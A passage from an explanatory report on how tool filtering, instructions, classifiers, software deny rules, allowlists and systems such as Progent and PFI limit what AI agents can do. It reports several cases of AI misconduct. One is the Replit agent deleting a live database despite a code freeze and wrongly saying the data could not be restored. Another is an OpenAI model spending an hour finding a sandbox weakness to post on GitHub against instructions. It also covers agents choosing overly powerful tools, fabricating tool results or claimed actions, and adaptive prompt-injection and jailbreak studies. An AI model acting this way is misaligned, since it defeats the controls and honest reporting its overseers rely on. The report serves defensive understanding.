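The rules show that filtering alone doesn't explain the 2.3%. If a planted instruction leads the agent to propose a single payment, the filter makes the payment tool available because the agent asked for it, so the judge has to stop the payment. Betser and colleagues found that more attacks succeeded when they removed the judge. AgenTRIM therefore combines tool removal with policy denial, and its low attack rate depends partly on a model's judgement. It also took about 1.85 times as long as the undefended agent and cost about twice as much.

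Most of the attacks that still worked against AgenTRIM came from one planted instruction, which only asked the agent to visit a web page. Fetching a page counts as low-risk by default, so the agent still had the tool, and the instruction worked about half the time. The accountant might reasonably classify her own assistant's web-fetching tool as high-risk, because a request to a web address can carry information out.

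All these figures come from tests of an older model against attacks with fixed wording. Current models may resist the same attacks better even without these defences, and an attacker who knew about the filter could write instructions that use only the tools likely to remain. The ranking of the defences is probably more informative than the percentages.

Developers also filter tools for reasons unrelated to security. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) notes that tools which look relevant but aren't needed at the current step can make an agent less reliable. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) predicts the next tool from earlier sequences of calls. With it, GPT-5.4 saw only 5 of 128 tools at a time and read 61% less text per step, yet matched the task success of an agent that saw all 128. Filtering therefore doesn't have to reduce the number of completed tasks, as it did in AgentDojo. But a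 filter built for efficiency may leave every hidden tool callable, and then it doesn't defend against a planted instruction.

### What a model does when the tool is missing

A model that lacks the tool for a job sometimes calls a tool that does not exist instead of saying so. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, measured how often ten models did this. Each model saw 10 tools from a register of 100 and received the same 60 requests, written to provoke mistakes, through each of two kinds of connection. One forced the model's output to fit the definitions of the listed tools. The other described the tools in the prompt and accepted any structured text the model returned, as many MCP connections do.

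Across all the models, Iyer counted 3 calls to invented tools through the first connection, all from two of the smallest models, and 34 through the second, looser connection. Size helped little on the second connection, where even the largest model, with 675 billion parameters, invented tools, including one for wiping a disk.

Iyer found 322 faulty calls of all types, including calls to real tools with made-up arguments. Claude Opus 4.8 made none through the first, stricter connection, but made them in 13% of requests through the second. It made none on the stricter connection partly because it was cautious, making no call at all in 70% of those requests. The requests were deliberately provocative, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

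An invented tool name is fairly harmless if the harness looks it up, finds nothing and returns an error. Iyer assumes a harness that runs anything no check has rejected, so the 322 is a count of attempts rather than damage. A more realistic danger is a harness that matches a misspelt name to the nearest real tool. In Iyer's benchmark, such matching let through about a third of the calls to nonexistent tools.

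Iyer also found that the models almost never called a real tool that the test had hidden from them, so leaving a tool's definition out of the context does prevent most unprompted use. Iyer then scripted 400 calls to hidden tools. Checking only whether the tool was in the full register let every call through, while checking against the tools currently on offer blocked them all. Both outcomes follow from how the checks work, but they show why a harness has to compare each call with the reduced list, since the full register still contains the removed tool.

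A model may also skip a tool call and invent the result. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined the runs in which 13 models had reached a wrong answer. It found fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of these runs, depending on the model, although the tools were available. In nearly all the cases where a commercial model ran no tool, it had written a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, and the harness accepted the answer and stopped before running the tool. Another model called its tools in 61% of runs under this harness and in 93.5% with its native format. The harness therefore caused much of the fabrication.

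*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested a related case, in which the model calls the right tool but gets nothing usable back. Some answers contained invented values, some treated missing data as zero, and others attributed the failure to a permission or policy that did not exist. Because the model's explanation may be wrong, a user who wants to know whether a tool is off should check the settings or the harness's log.

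The most awkward case for the accountant is when the assistant has no email tool but says it has emailed the client. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for training programs to detect such false statements, has a category for answers that claim or offer an action no available tool can perform. The accountant's requirement is still met, because no file has left the office. But the client is waiting for the summary, and the accountant, who thinks it was sent, has no reason to send it herself.

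Models can also turn to a different tool. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tested this with 296 tools, each paired with a request that only that tool could answer. In one version, the model had no tools. In the other, it had only tools that could not do the job, and the correct response was to say so. The paper's main claim is that improving a model's reasoning increases tool hallucination.

Sometimes the user wants the model to find a substitute for a missing tool. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) also withheld tools, but separated 261 cases in which a person could easily do the tool's work, such as adding two small numbers, from 314 in which a person could not. A model without its calculator does nothing wrong by adding 1 and 1 itself. But in the accountant's case, a substitute for the email tool, such as the document she shares with clients, could have the effect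 she was trying to prevent.

Removing a tool can make an agent less safe if the tool was a safeguard. Betser and colleagues gave an agent ten working tools and three policies. Each policy required the agent to run a particular safety tool alongside certain working tools. When they withheld the safety tools, the ordinary agent kept working and broke the policy every time, while AgenTRIM refused to run the working tools without their safeguards. An administrator removing tools would need to know about such dependencies, which a tool's name may not reveal.

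When a tool's definition is missing, the model isn't told why. If the accountant wants the assistant to stop and tell her that it can't send email, instead of looking for another way to reach the client, she has to say so in its instructions.

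## What does forbidding an action to the model guarantee?

Suppose the accountant keeps the email tool, which she uses every day, but adds a line to the assistant's standing instructions telling it never to send a private file to anyone outside the firm. The model can still call the tool, the harness still runs the call and the token still works. A private file now stays inside the firm only if the model declines every request that would send it out. The same request can get different answers, since most products choose a model's words partly at random. The instruction makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule one out.

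### Instructions, trained refusals and classifiers

An instruction is the easiest way to forbid an action. It takes effect at the model's next reply and can describe any action in ordinary words. But the model reads it alongside much other text, and later text can contradict it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that early developers added short lines such as "browsing: disable" to the prompt, and attackers soon learned to write the opposite.

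A trained refusal comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The developer trains the model on examples until it declines a type of request without a reminder, so nobody can remove the refusal by editing the prompt. But Christodorescu and colleagues point out that this training gives only a statistical guarantee, which varies with the input and the context. Trained refusals also reflect the developer's idea of harm. Emailing an invoice is normal, so a model is unlikely to refuse unless it has information about whose invoice it is.

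A classifier, often a small language model, scores each request, reply or proposed call. If the score passes a threshold, ordinary software blocks the action, whatever the main model outputs. The block is reliable, but the score is a judgement that can be wrong. A stricter threshold catches more bad actions but also stops more good ones. Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 emails, one of them the result of a planted instruction. A classifier that catches 99% of bad emails and wrongly flags 1% of good ones would stop about ten good emails along with the bad one. The accountant might well start routinely overriding it.

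### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a denial fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one failure in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a denial that fails 1% of the time, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
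| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Testing can't easily show that a failure rate is low enough. Suppose a vendor tries 300 attacks and none succeeds. If the true failure rate were 1%, this would still happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. A denial that passed it could still have a 63% chance of failing at least once in the next 100 attempts. The upper bound after n clean trials is about 3/n, so a vendor would need about 3,000 clean trials to claim a rate below 0.1%.

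A public competition gives an idea of how often agents follow planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts, about 3%, succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it.

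The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after 139 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and after 8 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against each model grew roughly in line with attempts, so the attackers had not run out of ideas by the end. But they could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which call they wanted the agent to make, advantages that a stranger writing to the accountant would probably lack. Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind.

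### Attackers who adapt

The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success. An attacker who sees how the model responds can discard wording that fails and improve wording that nearly works, so later attempts have a better chance. He can also reuse wording that succeeds. If 1% of possible wordings always get past a refusal, he needs about as many tries to find one as the formula predicts, but after that he succeeds on every attempt.

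Similarly, the 3/n bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. A test using three hundred old attacks copied from published papers gives very little evidence about whether a new attack will succeed.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. Some attacks came from a program that repeatedly rewrote the attack text and kept the versions that scored best, some from a model trained by trial and error, and some from a competition with over 500 participants. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

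The results were similar for defences that relied on prompts, training and classifiers:

- **Prompts.** Fixed attacks from AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against marking text and repeating the user's request, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.
- **Training.** One model trained to resist planted instructions had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo. The adapted attack raised it to 96%.
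- **Classifiers.** Adapted attacks beat three of the four classifiers more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of harmless text.

Stacking several classifiers did not solve the problem, because an attacker can look for one text that gets past all of them. Two checks that each miss 1% of attacks would both miss 0.01% only if their misses were independent. Keeping the design secret helped only a little. A defence called MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and compares the tool calls. Attackers beat it 76% of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

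These attackers had a lot of computing power and, when attacking classifiers, could see the score for each attempt. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker could break each defence, so their percentages don't predict how often ordinary users will suffer an attack. Attackers with fewer resources do worse. In *AutoDojo* (2026), an attacker with limited resources got past PIGuard 28.0% of the time in a test where fixed attacks never succeeded. Attacks tended to work considerably better when the user's request was vague, so the accountant has a reason to name the client and the document instead of telling the assistant to deal with her inbox.

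In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to make models reveal secrets in their instructions. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed everything within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer. The only defence that held was ordinary software that checked each reply before the user saw it. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easiest to write when the developer knows exactly which text must stay secret, as with a password.

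Newer models resist human attackers much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from the competition organisers' platform now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, then built an attacker out of many AI agents that share notes and compare their best attempts. It got planted instructions past even the most robust models they tested, and every model's resistance fell as the attacking agents became more capable. A low failure rate measured this year may therefore not hold against next year's attackers, even if the model doesn't change.

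Kurakin and colleagues also chose harmless goals for their attacks, such as logging a health reading while the user was booking a tutor. A model may refuse a harmful planted instruction because it is harmful rather than because it came from a stranger, and using harmless goals rules out that explanation. This matters to the accountant because the call that leaks her file could look just like the ones she asks for every day.

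### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

Even without an attacker, a model may do what its user would have forbidden. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied whether models use tools with more access than a task requires. They wrote 544 scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and education. Each scenario had one task and six tools, three with limited access and three with broader access. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could do the task alone, so a model never needed one with broader access.

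The first call to each limited tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call to the same tool would have worked. The stronger tools worked on the first call. Each model had up to five turns. Yang and colleagues counted a failure whenever a model used a stronger tool while it still had a limited one to try. In one scenario, a user asked the assistant to enrol a student in a biology course. Qwen3-4B chose an ordinary enrolment tool, received an error, and switched straight to an administrator's tool that ignored the enrolment rules, although two other ordinary tools were available.

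The table gives results for the 11 main models, both overall and for two of the five risk types. Each overall rate is the average of the paper's rates for all five types, weighted by the number of scenarios in each.

| Model | Used a stronger tool than needed, all scenarios | When the stronger tool skipped a safety check | When it affected more people or systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 87.1% | 37.4% |
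| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 74.1% | 28.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 41.4% | 24.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 49.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 45.7% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 19.0% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Errors made GPT-5.2 more likely to choose a stronger tool. It did so immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A test without errors would have made it look much safer than it was.

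Nobody had told the models in these runs to avoid the stronger tools, so the table shows their default behavior. Yang and colleagues then added a security instruction to the prompts of three small Qwen models, telling them to prefer the tools with the least access, to avoid elevated access unless strictly necessary, and to retry or try similar tools after an error before moving to a stronger one. The instruction reduced the use of stronger tools, but it had less effect after the limited tools had failed, even though it explicitly covered that situation.

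Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help either. One such method cut a small Mistral model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the model's use of unnecessarily strong tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The same training improved a Qwen model's score on the harm test but raised its use of unnecessarily strong tools from 50.4% to 60.7%. Enrolling a student is not harmful, so there is no obvious reason why training a model to refuse harmful requests would change which tool it uses for that task.

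Yang and colleagues had more success with training aimed directly at the problem. They first showed the three Qwen models 1,994 examples of good tool choices. Then they let the models practise on 1,199 other requests, with a reward of 1 for finishing the task using only limited tools and a penalty of 1 for turning to a stronger tool too early. The share of scenarios in which Qwen3-8B used an unnecessarily strong tool fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The other two models ended at 39.7% and 18.9%, and all three kept at least 95% of their scores on general tests. Training reduced the use of unnecessarily strong tools but didn't eliminate it, so an administrator who wanted to rule those tools out would have to remove them.

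The study ran entirely in a simulation where every limited tool failed at first, so rates in everyday use are probably lower.

### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app by describing it to an AI agent made by the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change a working system. According to Fortune (2025), the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

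SaaStr says the agent kept making changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze existed only in those messages. The app had a single database for both development and live data, and the agent had direct access to it, so nothing outside the model could have stopped the deletion. In SaaStr's view, enforcing a real freeze on Replit was impossible at the time.

The agent later wrote that it had "panicked" and ignored its instructions. Its account is weak evidence about the cause, since models also invent explanations for failed tool calls. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he then recovered it himself.

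Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. In a post reproduced by NDTV, he announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically". According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now read live data only through a read-only copy. The agent can still misunderstand or ignore an instruction, but it can't alter the live database directly.

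The agent can still change the live database indirectly. If it deletes a table or column in the development database, publishing the app applies the same change to the live one, though Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. Some older published apps may still share one database between development and live use, and an app can use an outside database that Replit doesn't manage, so a user needs to check which setup applies.

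According to Sawers (2025), Replit also added a mode that lets developers plan with the agent without altering the project's code or data. SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that it was a true code freeze. A user who switches back to the normal building mode would again rely on an instruction to stop the agent from changing the code.

### A model told to post only to Slack

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for long periods. In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model, a task taken from a public contest. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model found an improvement and submitted it on GitHub, following the contest's instructions instead of OpenAI's.

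In addition to the instruction, OpenAI used a sandbox meant to block the model's outside access. The model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and published its results.

OpenAI adds that earlier, less persistent models had given up on the GitHub submission when they could not get out of the sandbox. This suggests that the instruction to use only Slack had failed before and that the sandbox had prevented any visible consequences. An organisation in this position could easily credit the instruction with what the sandbox was doing. It could check its logs for blocked attempts to find out which one was stopping the model.

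OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it and used the method in their own record-breaking entries. Likewise, if the accountant's assistant emailed a file to the wrong client, deleting the message from her own mailbox would not remove the file from the client's.

Neither instruction in this case was malicious, and each made sense where it appeared. The developer expected its own instruction to take priority, but the model had to work out from the text which one did. The accountant could create the same conflict if her standing instructions forbade sending files out and a client's form asked for the completed copy by email.

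OpenAI paused access to the model after this and similar incidents. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this one to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it for the user to inspect. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions when OpenAI replayed earlier cases, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. But OpenAI gave no detection rate, and both measures still depend on a model's judgement.

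### One model with two sets of safeguards

A company can apply the same kind of denial to a whole product by offering one model in two versions with different safeguards, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The stricter version's safeguards decline some requests that the other version would answer. The underlying model can still do those tasks, so a customer whose request gets past the safeguards may get the model's full capability.

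The likely attacker is now the customer. A user's attempt to get past a model's own safeguards is called a jailbreak, and Nasr and colleagues also tested defences against jailbreaks. One of these defences, Circuit Breakers, trains a model to stop producing harmful text. The researchers' adapted attack got past it on every request in a standard test set.

The number of requests also matters. If the safeguards failed on one forbidden request in a million and customers made ten million such requests, the company should expect about ten failures. That would hardly matter if the failures were rude replies, but it would if they were working instructions for a dangerous weapon.

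The company can protect the choice of version differently, by having its servers check which version a customer's account may use. That check doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so a cleverly worded request would not defeat it, although a stolen password would.

Test results for a model alone don't carry over to a product that adds safeguards around it, or the reverse. Kurakin and colleagues, for example, switched off the safeguards outside the Gemini models, so their results apply only to the models, not to Google's products. A buyer reading a safety report needs to know which safeguards were running during the tests.

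### What judgement can do that a fixed rule cannot

The accountant's requirement is hard to write as a fixed rule. Software can compare a recipient's address with a list or refuse attachments from a particular folder, but it can't easily tell when the text of an email reveals a client's income. It also has trouble with an invoice that would breach confidentiality if sent to anyone but the client it names. A language model can read the invoice, the recipient's name and the earlier messages, and will probably get most such cases right.

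Judgement is also useful when steps that are harmless on their own are harmful together. The accountant wants her assistant to read files, summarise them and edit shared documents. A rule that checks one call at a time would allow every step, but a monitor that reads the whole session might detect that the summary came from a private file and that outsiders can open the document. OpenAI built its monitor for this reason.

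Nasr and colleagues broke the classifiers but still consider them a useful, if limited, part of a broader defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. For an office that mostly worries about mistakes and crude scams, that may be a large share of the risk.

An instruction can also give the model a reason for the prohibition. If the accountant writes that client files are confidential and that the assistant must not share them with outsiders by any means, the model can apply this to the web-fetching tool and the shared document as well as to email. It will sometimes fail, but removing the email tool would have left both other routes open.

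## What does a deny rule enforced in software guarantee?

An administrator can move the accountant's prohibition from the model's instructions into the harness, as a rule that refuses any email call with an attachment and a recipient outside the firm. The harness checks every proposed call before running it. A planted instruction can give the model any reason for sending the file, but the harness checks only the tool's name and arguments, so identical calls always get the same result.

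A deny rule enforced in software guarantees that every call it matches is blocked, but it doesn't cover any other calls. For example, if a rule denies emails with attachments and the model pastes a file's contents into the body instead, the rule doesn't match and the email goes out.

### How a rule engine decides

The rule engine is the part of the harness that compares calls with rules. In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks a call, an ask rule makes the program stop and prompt the user, and an allow rule lets a call run without a prompt. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. If none match, the outcome depends on the session's permission mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before running most shell commands that could change something.

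Claude Code checks deny rules before allow rules, so someone auditing a deny rule doesn't have to search the allow rules for exceptions. But this also means a user can't deny a whole family of commands and then allow one of them. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user denies every command for Amazon's cloud service but allows a harmless one that lists stored files, and Claude Code refuses that one too.

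When a line contains several shell commands, Claude Code splits it before checking it. A deny rule applies if it matches any part, while allow rules approve the line only if they cover every part that needs approval. For a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file, Claude Code denies access if a deny rule matches either the link or the file it points to, but an allow rule has to match both. If Claude Code can't fully parse a command, it asks the user.

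Organisations can add a hook, a program of their own that inspects each call and can block it. A hook can apply any test its author can code, such as looking up a recipient in the firm's client list. A deny rule still applies to calls that the hook allows.

### The text of a command and its effect

A rule can check an email's recipient directly because the email tool takes a few well-defined arguments. The tool that runs commands instead takes text that can make the computer do almost anything it is capable of. Claude Code compares this text with a pattern, but Anthropic warns that a pattern covers the form of a command that the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

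Let M be the set of calls that a deny rule matches, and E the set of calls that would have the effect the owner wants to prevent. The rule guarantees that no call in M will run. The owner wants no call in E to run, and she gets this only if

E ⊆ M

An administrator may be able to check this condition for a tool with three simple arguments. Checking it for shell commands is practically impossible, because countless commands can have the same effect and new programs add more.

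A pattern rule still prevents many accidents. If a model nearly always writes its deletion commands the same way, a rule against that form will catch nearly all of them. The protection is much weaker against an attacker, because a planted instruction can influence how the model writes the text that the rule examines.

Rules about files have a similar gap. If a rule forbids reading a file, Claude Code applies it to its own file tools and to common file commands it recognises. The rule doesn't stop a command that searches a whole folder without naming the file, or a script that opens the file itself. The harness checks only the launch of the script, and the operating system handles what the script opens.

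According to *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a University of Vermont guide for staff and students, Claude Code can reach the same files through its built-in file tools or through shell commands, and a control on either path doesn't automatically cover the other. The operating-system sandbox, for example, restricts shell commands but not the built-in reading tool. The university says the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox covers everything Claude Code reads. An administrator who wants to keep a folder private therefore has to block both paths to it.

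### Rules that match nothing

Some plausible rules have no effect. Many programming tools skip files listed in an "ignore file", so a user might create one called .claudeignore, but Claude Code doesn't use it. Claude Code also accepts a rule that denies its search tool access to a particular folder, but never checks searches against it. The user has to write a rule that denies reading the folder instead.

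A deny rule can also protect the wrong folder. On a Mac or Linux computer, a path that begins with a single slash normally starts at the top of the disk, but in a Claude Code rule it starts at a folder that depends on which settings file contains the rule. If a user denies "/secrets/" in her personal settings, the rule protects a folder inside Claude Code's configuration directory, and the secrets folder in her project stays readable.

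Rules about other arguments can miss in the same way. A user can write a rule to stop helper agents from running on a particular AI model. The rule matches a call that uses the model's short name, but not one that uses the full identifier or omits the model argument.

Claude Code's startup warnings can't catch a valid rule that protects the wrong folder, because the program has no information about which folder the user meant. The user can test whether the rule protects the right folder by putting a harmless file there and asking the assistant to open it, once with the file tool and once with a command.

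### Rules that cover only some versions of a product

GitHub lets administrators on its business plans list files that Copilot, its coding assistant, should ignore, such as every file named "secrets.json". GitHub (2025) extended these exclusions to Copilot on its website in January 2025, as a preview. But GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* warned that Copilot's command-line program and the Agent mode of Copilot Chat in code editors did not support them. An administrator could therefore exclude a file, check in an ordinary chat that Copilot ignored it, and still leave it available to Agent mode, which carries out tasks with much less supervision.

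GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) announced on 2 September that Copilot's command-line program and separate app now respected exclusions. It did not mention Agent mode in code editors, which GitHub has listed, along with Edit mode, as not supporting exclusions. GitHub also warns that an editor can indirectly pass Copilot some information from an excluded file, such as the types of data the file defines.

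Newer versions of Claude Code also apply deny rules in more cases. Since version 2.1.257, a rule against reading a file has applied when a shell command redirects the file into another program. Since version 2.1.290, it has also applied when a user pastes the path of an image into a prompt. Two employees with identical settings could therefore have different protection if one of them hadn't updated Claude Code.

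### Why allowlists fail more safely

A denylist works only if its author has thought of every call in E. An allowlist has a different condition. If A is the set of calls that it permits, the owner needs

A ∩ E = ∅

No permitted call may have the unwanted effect. Whoever writes the list still has to understand its entries, but doesn't have to imagine everything left off it.

A pattern that fails to match has different effects on an allowlist and a denylist. Anthropic gives the example of a rule meant to let a download program contact only GitHub. The pattern misses commands that put their parts in a different order, use HTTPS, or reach GitHub through a shortened link. On an allowlist, each miss triggers a permission prompt, but a similar pattern used on a denylist to block a site would let the missed requests through.

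An allowlist can still allow too much. Some programs exist to launch other programs, so a broad rule that allows one of them also allows whatever it launches. Anthropic advises users to write a separate rule for each program they want launched that way. An entry can also be less safe than it looks. If the accountant allows her assistant to edit the document she shares with clients, the assistant can use those edits to send out a private file.

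### What a monitor cannot enforce

Even a perfectly written rule can't express everything the accountant might want. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it just before a violation. Firewalls, reference monitors and rule engines in a harness all work this way. Their decisions can depend on what the program has done so far and is about to do, but not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

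Schneider showed that a policy must meet three conditions before a monitor of this type can enforce it:

1. The policy must judge each run of the program by itself. If Π is the set of all possible runs, the program complies exactly when every run σ in Π passes some test p(σ).
2. A violation must be permanent. If a run has failed the test by some step, nothing that happens later can make it acceptable.
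3. Every violation must happen at an identifiable point. If a run fails the test, it has already failed after some finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a policy that meets these conditions a safety property, which roughly means that some bad thing never happens. Schneider's example is "no Send after FileRead". The monitor starts in a state where the program may send messages. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to a second state. If the program tries to send a message after that, the monitor stops it.

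"No information leaks" is not a safety property. Suppose two assistants read a client's accounts and then write a short note in a document that outsiders can see.

| | Note if the client made a profit | Note if the client made a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | "Accounts done" | "Accounts done" |
| Assistant B | "Accounts done" | "Accounts finished" |

Only B's note reveals the result, and only to someone who knows how B chooses its words. In a profitable year, the two assistants take exactly the same steps, reading the file and writing "Accounts done", so a monitor watching one of these runs must treat them alike. Telling them apart would require knowing what each would have written if the client had made a loss.

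Monitors described as preventing leaks therefore enforce a rule stricter than "no leaks". The rule against sending after reading would prevent B's leak, but it would also block A's harmless note. That would be a serious problem for the accountant, because a large part of what she wants the assistant to do is read an invoice and then email a summary.

The stricter rule also works only if its author has identified every way to send a message. Schneider warned that some of them may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Finding them all is the same problem as making M cover all of E.

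Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties, because a monitor has to be able to stop the event a rule forbids. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource, which a monitor can't enforce because it can't stop time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, develops this point into a more general theory that separates actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The accountant's harness can prevent her assistant from editing the shared document, but it can't prevent a client from reading what is already there.

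Schneider's result doesn't apply to software that analyses a whole program before the program runs, because it can consider every possible run. An AI agent normally has no fixed program to analyse. Christodorescu and colleagues describe two designs, CaMeL and FIDES, in which the agent first writes its plan as code. Other software can then analyse how data would move through the plan.

### Progent

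*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model that writes rules with ordinary software that enforces them. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids matching calls. Progent checks the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows, so it works mainly as an allowlist.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed.

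1. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model reads the user's request and the list of tools and writes the first policy. It permits only a search for Alice's email.
2. The agent finds the email, which asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The policy-writing model proposes to permit reading email, looking up the Slack account and posting to Slack.
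3. An SMT solver, a program that checks logical statements, compares the old and new policies. The new one permits calls that the old one didn't, so Progent requires approval.
4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes to limit posts to that name. The solver finds that this only removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
5. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the policy-writing model is fooled and proposes to permit this, the change adds a permission, so it needs approval. If nobody approves, Progent blocks the forwarding and the agent posts its summary.

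If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P permits, Progent automatically replaces P with P′ only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink between one approval and the next, however badly the language model performs.

When Progent blocks a call, its default message tells the agent to "try other tools or arguments". This is reasonable with an allowlist, since every alternative has to pass the same policy. With a denylist, the message could lead the agent to look for a call that the list doesn't cover.

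Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and on ASB, a benchmark with ten other scenarios. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rates were 70.3% without it and 3.9% with it. The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Betser and colleagues, because attacks on the undefended agent succeeded less often in their AgentDojo tests.

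These runs approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore stopped nothing, and the 1.0% measures how well a language model writes policies, not how well the guarantee works. Much of the protection came from the first policy, which the model writes before an attacker can influence it. With that policy and no later changes, the AgentDojo attack success rate was 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate was 0%. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so this review should take little of a user's time.

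Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks designed to defeat Progent, including planted instructions for the policy-writing model to permit the attacker's tool. These raised the attack success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval. This is encouraging, but Nasr and colleagues needed much more extensive attacks to break some of the defences they tested.

Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs. If an accountant asks an AI agent to email an invoice summary to a client, the policy has to permit that email. A planted instruction could then add another client's figures to the text. In the paper's example, the rule for Slack posts restricts the recipient but accepts any message.

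The installation method also affects which tools Progent can check. A developer can build it into the agent, where it can check every tool. A user who can't change the agent can run Progent as a proxy between the agent and its external tools, but then it can't check built-in tools that don't go through the proxy.

### Prompt Flow Integrity

In these examples, Progent's rules limit who receives a message but not where its text came from. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) presents PFI, a system that tracks the source. It splits the assistant into two agents. The trusted agent has all the user's permissions but reads only her request and data from sources on a trusted list. The untrusted agent can read anything the trusted agent passes it, but has few or no permissions.

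Suppose a user asks for a summary of recent news and wants it emailed to Alice.

1. The trusted agent searches the web. PFI stores the articles and gives the agent only labels, such as "#DATA0", so it never reads the text.
2. The trusted agent sends the labels to the untrusted agent and asks for a summary.
3. The untrusted agent reads the articles. A planted instruction may take it over, but it has no tool for sending email. PFI stores its summary under another label.
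4. The trusted agent proposes an email to Alice with that label in the body. The untrusted agent would not have had permission to send this email, so PFI shows the user the text, its source and its destination, and asks her to approve it.

Some tasks require the agent to follow outside text, such as a guide to installing a program. The trusted agent can ask to read the guide as instructions, but PFI shows it to the user for approval first.

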